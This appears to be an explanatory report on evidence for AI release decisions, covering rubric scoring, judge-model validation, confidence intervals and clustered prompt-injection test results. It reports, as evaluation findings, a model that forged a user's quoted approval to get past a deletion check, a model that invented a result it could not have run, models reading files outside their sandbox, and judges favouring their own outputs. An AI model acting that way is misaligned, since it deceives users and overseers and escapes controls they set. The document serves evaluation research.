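# Using evidence from model internals with rubric scores, samples and human review in AI release decisions

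## What must a release decision settle for a system whose outputs vary?

A release decision is a developer's choice to ship a finished AI system, ship it with limits, delay it, or withdraw it if people already have it. For ordinary software, this choice depends heavily on tests. An engineer gives the program an input, compares the output with the expected one, and can count on getting the same output tomorrow. But systems built on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs on different tries. A team can measure how often such a system does something, but can't establish from one try whether it does.

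Developers usually publish their testing in a system card, a report on a model's testing and risks issued at release. The fullest public example, at over 200 pages, is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A system card is the developer's own account of its evidence and reasoning, and tairc points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* that it can disclose the basis of a decision without proving that the decision was right.

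### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which should eliminate chance.

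In practice it doesn't, and the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, attributes this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

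The difference is usually tiny, but changing a single token can be enough to change the outcome. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a command line. They gave one agent the same programming task twice at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens matched, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched only one file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

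Tools also make outputs vary. A command may time out on one run and not on the next, and whatever it returns joins the context, the text from which the model computes its next step. Long conversations add variation because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. When a session outgrows the available space, the software may also compress the older parts, which Anthropic warns can further change how a model acts. Anthropic lists very long sessions among the potential blind spots of its automated audit.

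Longer tasks are likely to vary more, and a small experiment is consistent with this. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent that tests car infotainment systems ran six scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. Most of the instability came from runs that stopped with an error, and the verdicts the agent did reach were consistent.

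### What a single pass leaves open

The programming example is one case from a large dataset. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent set-ups on 500 software tasks ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in total. Although nothing changed between runs, the gap between a set-up's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One of the stronger agents solved 63.5% of tasks on average, 76.2% at least once in five tries, and 49.1% in all five. All three figures are accurate, but the last is probably the most useful to someone who plans to give the agent the same kind of job every day.

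Some systems look much steadier, but individual results can change between runs even when the average barely does. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same job all scored close to 96%, yet the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports a clearer case in a diffusion language model, a type that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing left to right. Changing only the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws, altered about 12% of the model's answers on one benchmark, while average accuracy barely moved.

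Not all variation in outputs matters. Two refund emails that are worded differently but pay out the same sum are equivalent for the customer's purposes. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation inside the system can be irrelevant as long as the results are equivalent for the process that uses them. A release decision therefore requires knowing how often variation changes a result in a way that matters to that process.

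Failures are as hard to interpret as passes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the same agent test can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system, and that developers may be unable to tell a real defect from chance variation in sampling or a problem in the environment. Software engineers call such tests flaky and are often tempted to rerun them until they pass. With a non-deterministic system, doing so discards the finding, which is the failure rate itself, such as one run in eight.

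Many teams handle this by setting a threshold. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines*, the software company's in-house rules, give the example of a requirement that at least 85% of a feature's explanations be technically correct. The company's framework runs each test input "at least once". A threshold is better than a single pass, but it still discards most of what the team has learned, as an invented case shows.

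Suppose two systems that manage customer records must each handle at least 95% of test cases correctly to pass. The first handles 97 of 100 correctly and the second handles 9,700 of 10,000, so both pass with a score of 97%. The first system's three failures are badly formatted dates, but the second system's 300 failures include four in which it deleted a customer's data.

The first result is less certain than the second. With 100 cases, a true success rate anywhere from about 91% to 99% would fit it reasonably well, so that system may be below the bar. The second system's rate is almost certainly within half a point of 97%. The failures also differ in severity. Deleting data is a severe failure, meaning its harm is too large for good results elsewhere, such as correctly formatted dates, to offset.

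The first system's clean record on deletions is weak evidence that it is safer than the second, because it was tested on so few cases. Even if it deleted data as often as the second, four times in 10,000, there would be no deletions in a test of 100 cases about 96% of the time.

### The thing under judgment

The system people use is a configuration of several parts: the weights (the large set of numbers that make up the trained model), a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), tools, and classifiers (separate checks that screen requests and answers). Hardly anyone uses the weights on their own.

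Configuration can make a large difference. Anthropic put harmful requests to Fable 5.1 in two configurations with identical weights. With no system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless by its deliberately strict grading. On the consumer site claude.ai, with a nearly final system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The share of harmful responses fell by a factor of about eleven, while refusals of innocent requests rose slightly, from 0% to 0.34%.

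Classifiers can change which model answers. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, the request usually goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The outside firm Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on coding tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The attacks worked 9.26% of the time. But Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate therefore reflects Opus 4.8 almost entirely, but it is still the right number for users of that configuration, because they would get the older model too.

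This is why it is risky to assume that two systems behave alike because they share weights. When Anthropic launched the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it reasoned that their alignment (roughly, how far a model avoids deception, cooperation with misuse and other unwanted conduct) would be similar because they were the same underlying model. For the September pair, Anthropic ran its audit with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on. Fable 5.1 was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. The June reasoning was close to correct, but Anthropic had to measure the difference to find that out.

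Anthropic's arrangement is not unusual. According to tairc, OpenAI's GPT-5 consisted of a faster model, a reasoning model, a router that chose between them, and smaller fallback models. If one part changes, earlier results may no longer apply, even if the screen looks the same to the user.

The use matters as well as the configuration. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that approval should cover a system in a particular domain, never a model in general. Their best evidence is a field experiment with management consultants. AI help improved the consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't approve every use one by one, so in practice the principle constrains the developer less than the hospital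 or bank that builds on the model. It still rules out treating a good score on one task as permission to use the system for a similar one.

### The options

Full release makes the system available to everyone with its ordinary protections. It suits a system whose failures would be tolerable when the measured failure rate is multiplied by the expected number of users.

There are two options between that and holding the system back, and Anthropic used both for the same weights. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. Fable 5.1 is open to the public with added safeguards in those areas. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for these safeguards and says that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless work. Limited access also provides evidence about real use from a small group of known users before a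 public release.

Delay makes sense when the problem is in the model's general behaviour and no filter can contain it, or when the tests are too limited to support any choice. It is also the option with the least public documentation, because developers normally publish system cards only for models they release.

Withdrawal lets a developer act on evidence that arrives after release. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after sycophantic behaviour, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, had reached users. Konrad and colleagues want developers to prepare for withdrawal by setting written thresholds, naming the person who decides, and recording how long action takes once the system crosses a threshold. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the servers, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

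### Five kinds of evidence

A team choosing among these options needs to know how good the outputs are, how often they go wrong, how bad the worst ones are, what produces the outputs, and what happens in real use. Each of these questions requires a different kind of evidence.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with levels, for scoring an output. Descript, a company with an AI agent for editing video, built its tests around three criteria: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". People scored the outputs at first. According to Anthropic, the company later moved to judge models, which are language models that score outputs against a rubric, and had people check the scoring periodically. Rubric scores measure how well an output meets the written criteria, but not whether those criteria cover the right things. If the rubric doesn't mention deleting files, an answer that deletes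 files can get full marks.

To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, the team runs the same inputs many times and reports the rate with a confidence interval, a range from a procedure that would contain the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests. The rate holds for the situations tested and may not carry over to others. Testing can also miss very rare behaviour. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing, since no feasible number of trials could characterise some behaviours well. One of its outside partners saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, in one of thousands of trials, and a slightly smaller test could easily have missed it.

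Human review means people reading transcripts, especially the worst ones. Reviewers can judge how serious a failure is, what led up to it and whether the judge model scored it sensibly. They can't measure how often failures occur, because there are too many transcripts to read. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts in an assessment that generated tens of thousands. Reviewers can also be wrong. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them.

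Internals evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers use it to look for things that the output leaves out. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that a new game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, though it couldn't run anything. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into text descriptions, which indicated at that point in the reply that the model was inventing the result. Such a finding is evidence about whether a falsehood was a slip or a fabrication. It doesn't show how often users will encounter falsehoods, and information inside a model may not determine what the model does. One clinical study cited by Konrad and colleagues found a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting a hazard in the model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour.

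The fifth kind is the production monitor, an automated check that scans real use for unwanted behaviour. It can catch behaviour that no tester thought to test for. While Anthropic's staff were using Fable 5.1 internally, the company's monitoring found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model got past the check by inventing a quotation in which the user approved it. Anthropic puts cases of this type at under 0.01% of the completions it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million. Monitors can flag only what their designers built them to detect, and they need real use to scan. Before launch, the only users are the developer's own staff and a few partners, who may not ask for the same things as the public.

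## What does a rubric score measure?

A team writes a rubric by splitting a vague question, such as whether a response is good, into smaller questions that a scorer can answer by looking at the output. The final score depends heavily on choices unrelated to the system under test, such as how the team combines the scorer's answers and who or what scores the output.

### Writing the criteria

For the agent that manages customer records, "Handles the request professionally" is a poor criterion because two people can read the same output and reasonably disagree. "Changes only the records named in the request" is much better because a scorer can compare the records before and after. Some qualities come in degrees, and scorers may give the same output different levels unless the team describes what they would see at each level. For the agent's closing report, level 0 might be no mention of the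 changes, level 1 a list of the changed records, and level 2 the same list with the old and new values.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judge models and three people scored the same items under different rubrics. On a rubric with checkable criteria, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports a similar pattern, with the highest agreement on structured criteria and the lowest on presentation and form.

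If a criterion is concrete enough, a program can check it without a judge. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests how well agents follow long instructions, each of the 824 criteria comes with a small program that inspects the files and services the agent leaves behind. About 72% of the criteria require a result, such as a ticket assigned to the right person. The others forbid something, and *HANDBOOK.md* calls failures on these "the expensive ones" because they are confident, irreversible actions that a policy ruled out. Such criteria are easy to leave out of a rubric because they describe things nobody asked for.

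### Averages, cutoffs and vetoes

The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey AI, has over 1,200 tasks of the kind a law firm partner might give an associate. Each task has between 23 and 194 criteria, with a median of 56. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 19.09% of tasks. About four in five deliverables therefore had at least one unmet requirement that somebody would have to find, even though the average might lead a partner to expect nearly finished work.

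The gap is smaller than it would be if failures fell at random across criteria. In that case, a task with 56 criteria would pass in full only about 0.5% of the time. Failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks, and it would be useful to know which ones.

In June, Anthropic had reported 92.0% and 16.91% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. Anthropic has since changed its grading software, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the newer model's, which show more tasks completed but slightly fewer criteria met. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), which studies agents picking up another agent's unfinished work, provides a clearer example. Giving the Kimi model a structured record of the work so far let it complete 67 more tasks in full, even though its average score fell by 3.33 points.

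The better figure to use depends on how serious it is to miss a criterion. *APEX-Agents* (2026) ranks systems by the share of tasks that meet every criterion, because it treats every criterion as essential. It also reports the average, which is more useful for training because it reflects partial progress. Developers don't always publish both. For GDP.pdf, a test of document reading, Anthropic gives the average (85.4% for Fable 5.1 without tools) instead of the strict pass rate. A buyer can't work out from the average alone how many of the 100 tasks the model got completely right.

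A cutoff turns a rubric score into a pass or a fail. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, passes a run if it scores at least 85% overall and no component falls below 3. Under this rule 31.72% of runs pass. With a cutoff of 75% the figure would be 53.86%, and with 95% it would be 7.38%. The ranking of systems hardly changes between cutoffs of 75% and 90%, so the cutoff matters little for choosing the best system. But a release decision depends on whether that system is good enough, and the choice of cutoff greatly affects the answer.

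The rule about components is a mild form of veto, a criterion that can fail an output whatever its total score. Without the rule, only five more runs would have passed, but those are the runs in which a good total hid a serious weakness. *sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, fails any attempt that misses even one criterion marked "crux" or "critical". *ShellBench* (2026) labels criteria as concerning correctness or safety and requires a run to meet all of them. A run doesn't pass if the judge finds a criterion ambiguous.

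A rubric needs a veto for severe failures. Without one, an agent that deletes a customer's data but meets the other 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria scores 95%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly argues that developers should report capability and behavioral robustness separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

### Anthropic's automated audit

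Anthropic uses rubric scoring on a much larger scale to assess alignment, in what it calls an automated behavioral audit. The audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They cover attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave unprompted, and routine work.

An investigator model builds a scenario for the model under test from a description. It can write the system prompt, play the user, and either make up tool results or connect the model to real tools on isolated computers. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations per model, using Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards as investigators. Mythos 5 was also the judge, scoring the transcripts on several dozen dimensions such as fraud, sycophancy and false claims of having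 finished a task.

The judge scores every transcript on every dimension that could in principle apply, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. This can catch problems in unexpected places, but it also makes the averages hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of 4,100 investigations score 8 out of 10 for a harmful behavior and the rest score 1. The average is then about 1.09, which looks reassuring regardless of what happened in those 50. Adding more finance scenarios would lower it further even if the model didn't change.

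For this reason Anthropic considers the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models". If two models face the same scenarios and judge, the choice of scenarios affects both averages. On these scores, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behavior overall and better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. A comparison can show that a new model behaves no worse than one already in use, but the audit can't establish whether the older model was safe enough.

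Anthropic lists seven potential blind spots:

- Simulated scenarios don't follow the distribution of real use, and may not unfold as real ones would.
- Flaws in the sandboxes can tip off the model that it is in a test.
- Very long sessions get limited coverage, although it may take many turns to talk a model into misbehaving.
- The investigator plays any other agents in a scenario, which may not reproduce how groups of agents really interact.
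- Most investigations are in English, so the scores give too little weight to misbehavior that is more common in other languages.
- The audit uses jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) mostly to look for misuse, and doesn't examine subtler changes in behavior after a jailbreak.
- Models sometimes look for holes in the sandbox when a task is impossible without leaving it, and Anthropic thinks many more scenarios should test this.

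Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the whole alignment assessment. Mythos 5 pointed out thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors, a gap missing from the list. The criticism was fair, but Mythos 5 had also been an investigator and the judge, so anything it systematically overlooks could have gone unnoticed at all three stages. Anthropic's description of the audit gives no figures for how often the judge's scores matched those of human readers.

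### Checking the judge against people

To get such figures, a team has people label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares the two sets of labels. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of verdicts that match. It makes sense to compare this with how often people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria, and a single judge verdict matched a reviewer's 89.9% of the time. By that measure, the judge was as good as a second person. In *LexRubric* (2026), which covers open-ended legal tasks, the judge matched legal experts on 79.36% of items.

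In some fields, human marks are an unreliable standard. *BenGER* found that the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same legal answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average. It also found that a judge's marks for whether the result was correct had a correlation with people's marks of 0.76 for answers written by humans but 0.62 for answers written by language models. A team should therefore check its judge on outputs from the system it plans to release.

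Agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 3% of outputs are bad, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 97% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be 0 for this judge. *SLR-Eval* reports a kappa of 0.74, and *LexRubric* reports 0.589.

Sensitivity and specificity are two other rates that are more useful for a release decision. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it does not flag. A judge that approves everything has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

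### From the flagged rate to the true rate

The share of outputs that a judge flags is generally not the share that are bad. It consists of the bad outputs that the judge catches plus the acceptable ones that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

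Suppose a judge flags 3% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. The true rate of bad outputs is then 0.015 / 0.785, or about 1.9%. In 10,000 outputs, about 191 are bad, and the judge catches 153 of them and misses 38. It also flags 147 of the 9,809 acceptable outputs, for a total of 300 flags. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge is wrong about only 1.5% of acceptable outputs.

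*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the raw rate from an imperfect judge tends to overstate low true rates and understate high ones. For the judge in this example, the switch happens at a true rate of about 7%. If more outputs than that were bad, the flagged rate would make the system look safer than it is.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity used in it. Suppose the 98.5% specificity was estimated from 200 acceptable outputs, three of which the judge wrongly flagged. A judge with a true specificity anywhere from about 95.7% to 99.5% could easily have produced that result. At 99.5% the corrected failure rate would be 3.1%, at 97% it would be zero, and below 97% the formula gives a negative number. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the corrected rate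 would rise only to 2.2%.

Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labeled sample as well as from the test itself. Running a judge on more outputs is easy, so the human sample usually limits precision. They suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind of output would narrow the interval most. For rare failures, most of those labels should go to acceptable outputs, because that is where the false alarms come from.

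Another approach, prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 *Science* paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues. It combines many judge scores with a few human ones, and it works for both numerical scores and yes-or-no verdicts. A team using this method averages the judge's scores over all outputs, then adjusts the result by the average difference between human and judge scores in a random sample that both have scored.

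For example, a judge might flag 3% of 10,000 outputs, and people might then label a random 500 of them. If the judge flagged 4% of that sample but people found only 2.6% to be bad, the judge overstated the rate by 1.4 percentage points. The estimate for the full set is therefore 3% minus 1.4 points, or 1.6%. The human labels alone would have given 2.6%, but the method corrects for the sample happening to contain a higher share of flagged outputs than the full set.

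The gain depends on how closely the judge matches human labels on individual outputs. In the method's basic form, if the judge and the human labels disagree on about as many outputs as there are bad ones, the adjustment is roughly as noisy as the human labels alone. Keeping disagreements below that level is hard when failures are rare. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to evaluating rankings. Lee and colleagues warn that the method can give biased results if the labeled sample differs from the outputs under test, and show that the Rogan–Gladen formula can avoid this. But the formula needs the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets, and the *BenGER* results suggest they may not be.

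Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels are wrong, the measured sensitivity and specificity describe how well the judge agrees with a particular annotator. A judge that repeats its annotators' mistakes will therefore score well on both measures.

### Favoritism and shared mistakes

Some judges' scores are consistently too high or too low. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones, one judge set-up gave an average score of 0.83 where people gave 0.70. Length can also raise scores, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with doctors' detailed criteria, Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% before Anthropic applied a penalty for long answers and 60% after.

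Judges may also favor their own work. To test for this, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior, telling it either that Claude had produced them or that another developer's model had. It scored the same transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told they were Claude's. The effect is small, though Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show it clearly. It would matter most in comparisons between Claude and competing models, because in the audit's comparisons between Claude models, any leniency would probably apply to all of them.

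Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found larger effects in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which tested twelve models as both writers and judges. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of other judges would justify, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. The Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves on this benchmark. Criteria that penalize an answer for doing something were more prone to the bias than criteria that reward it. This is a problem for safety rubrics, because many of their criteria penalize.

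GPT-5 favored its own code even when the grading criteria were objective. Its verdicts on programming tasks were correct 97% of the time overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in code from unrelated models. Running the test would have shown whether the code passed, so there is little reason to ask a judge model about anything a program can check.

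Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several developers reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. Panels also do little about mistakes that the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that picks from fixed answers without writing text. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to make different mistakes.

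The judges did worst on criteria with levels. On each of seven sets of such criteria, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. In one set, always giving the same level, regardless of the answer, matched the human labels 60.0% of the time, and none of the three language models did as well. Some of the shortfall may come from conventions that the human raters followed but the judges' rubrics didn't include, which is a good reason to anchor the levels.

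A judge can also be consistent without being right. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, one judge scored the same responses five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of items. That rules out much random noise in the grading, but a judge that made the same mistake every time would be just as consistent.

Clarifying the rubric may not help either, and a team that checks only whether its judges agree with each other could miss this. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change.

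## How many samples are enough?

The number of samples needed depends on how rare the failure is and how big a difference would change the decision. Two hundred runs may be enough to judge the quality of an agent's reports, but they are far too few to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance that it deletes a customer's data.

### From a pass rate to an interval

Suppose the agent that manages customer records passes 184 of 200 test cases, or 92%. Another 200 similar cases would probably give a slightly different figure, because the cases differ and the agent varies from run to run. A confidence interval estimates how far off the 92% could be for these reasons.

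Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. If the true pass rate is p, a single result has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. When n is large, the average follows a bell curve and lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. Nobody knows p, so the basic formula uses the measured rate, p̂, in its place:

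p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 184 passes in 200, this gives 88.2% to 95.8%.

Substituting p̂ for p makes the interval unreliable when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If the agent passes all 200 cases, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never fails. With 198 passes, the upper end is 100.4%, which is impossible. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 cases has about a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the interval has zero width and misses the true rate.

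Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test results with known true rates. With 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over all true rates from 0% to 100%, so it understates the shortfall for systems that rarely fail.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It includes every true rate p for which the measured rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives the two ends, with z = 1.96:

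(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 184 passes in 200, the Wilson interval is 87.4% to 95.0%. It extends further below the observed 92% than above it because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely, which Bowyer and colleagues also recommend, gives almost the same range.

If the team requires a pass rate of at least 90%, this result is inconclusive. With 92% still passing, the team would need about 865 cases for the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. In general, halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases.

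### When nothing fails

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no failures, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The team therefore needs 30,000 runs without a deletion to support a claim that the agent deletes data in fewer than one in 10,000 runs. If one deletion occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

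In Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios when the strongest safeguards were on. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

The attacker made ten attempts on each scenario, for a total of 1,100. Dividing by 1,100 instead would give a bound of 0.27%, which would be right only if ten attempts on one scenario were as informative as attempts on ten different ones.

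### Ten attempts on one scenario

Repeated attempts on the same scenario aren't independent. In Anthropic's results without the safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios, but they were all in 10. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the result of the first attempt on a scenario helps predict the results of the next nine.

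Statisticians call this clustering and adjust for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and r is the correlation between two attempts on the same scenario. The attempts are independent if r is 0, and all attempts on a scenario have the same result if r is 1. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,100 attempts count as only 200 independent ones. The upper bound on the success rate per attempt is then about 1.5%, over five times the bound calculated as if all 1,100 were independent.

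The correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. In the test without safeguards, the correlation was between about 0.2 and 0.7, depending on how the 29 successes were divided among the 10 scenarios.

Extra attempts at the same scenarios soon add little information. With 110 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same scenario, ten attempts per scenario are equivalent to 200 independent attempts, and no number of repeats can raise that above 220. Writing another 110 scenarios would double these figures. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small tests, the usual standard errors adjusted for clustering still gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every test size they tried.

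Whether more attempts are useful depends on what the team wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in it. Repeating the same questions can measure benchmark accuracy almost perfectly, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the test contains only some of the possible questions. A release decision usually needs generalized accuracy, because users will bring their own questions.

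Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, compares two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One involved reading simple tables and the other judging whether arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. A team with a limited budget would do better to add new questions to the table test and to repeat the existing questions on the logic test.

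### Attempt rates and scenario rates

Clustering also means that one set of results can produce two very different success rates. Anthropic publishes both for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, strongest safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Browser, no added safeguards | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
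| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, with a check on tool results | 200 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |

Across 8,000 attempts in the coding test, 9.26% succeeded, but the attacker eventually got through in 31 of 40 scenarios (77.5%). The attempt rate applies to someone facing a single attack chosen at random, and the scenario rate to someone whose attacker can keep trying. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt, so allowing 200 tries per scenario without that risk favors the attacker.

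The success rates per attempt and per scenario can lead to different conclusions about a safeguard. The check on tool results cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but vulnerable scenarios by less than half. The two rates can also lead to different comparisons between models. Without the check, 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, far below the rate for Fable 5.1. But attacks succeeded in 27 of 40 scenarios, so a persistent attacker would have found the two models almost equally vulnerable.

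The scenario rate has a wide interval, about 62% to 88% by Wilson's formula, because there are only 40 scenarios. For the attempt rate, the basic formula gives 8.6% to 9.9%, which is too narrow because it treats all 8,000 attempts as independent. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between attempts at the same scenario would make them equivalent to about 196 independent attempts and widen the interval to roughly 5% to 13%.

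In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. Opus 5's observed rate was two and a half times as high, but Anthropic rightly says the difference can't be distinguished from noise. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, seven successes would split at least as unevenly as five to two about 45% of the time. Reliably telling rates like these apart would take around 17,000 independent attempts on each system.

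These attempts aren't independent either. All five successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 came from two different scenarios. Opus 5 therefore did worse when measured by attempts and Fable 5.1 did worse when measured by scenarios, but there are too few successes for either ranking to mean much.

### Comparing a candidate with the current version

A release often replaces an existing version, so the team also needs to know whether the new one is better. The most efficient way to find out is to run both on the same cases and compare the results case by case.

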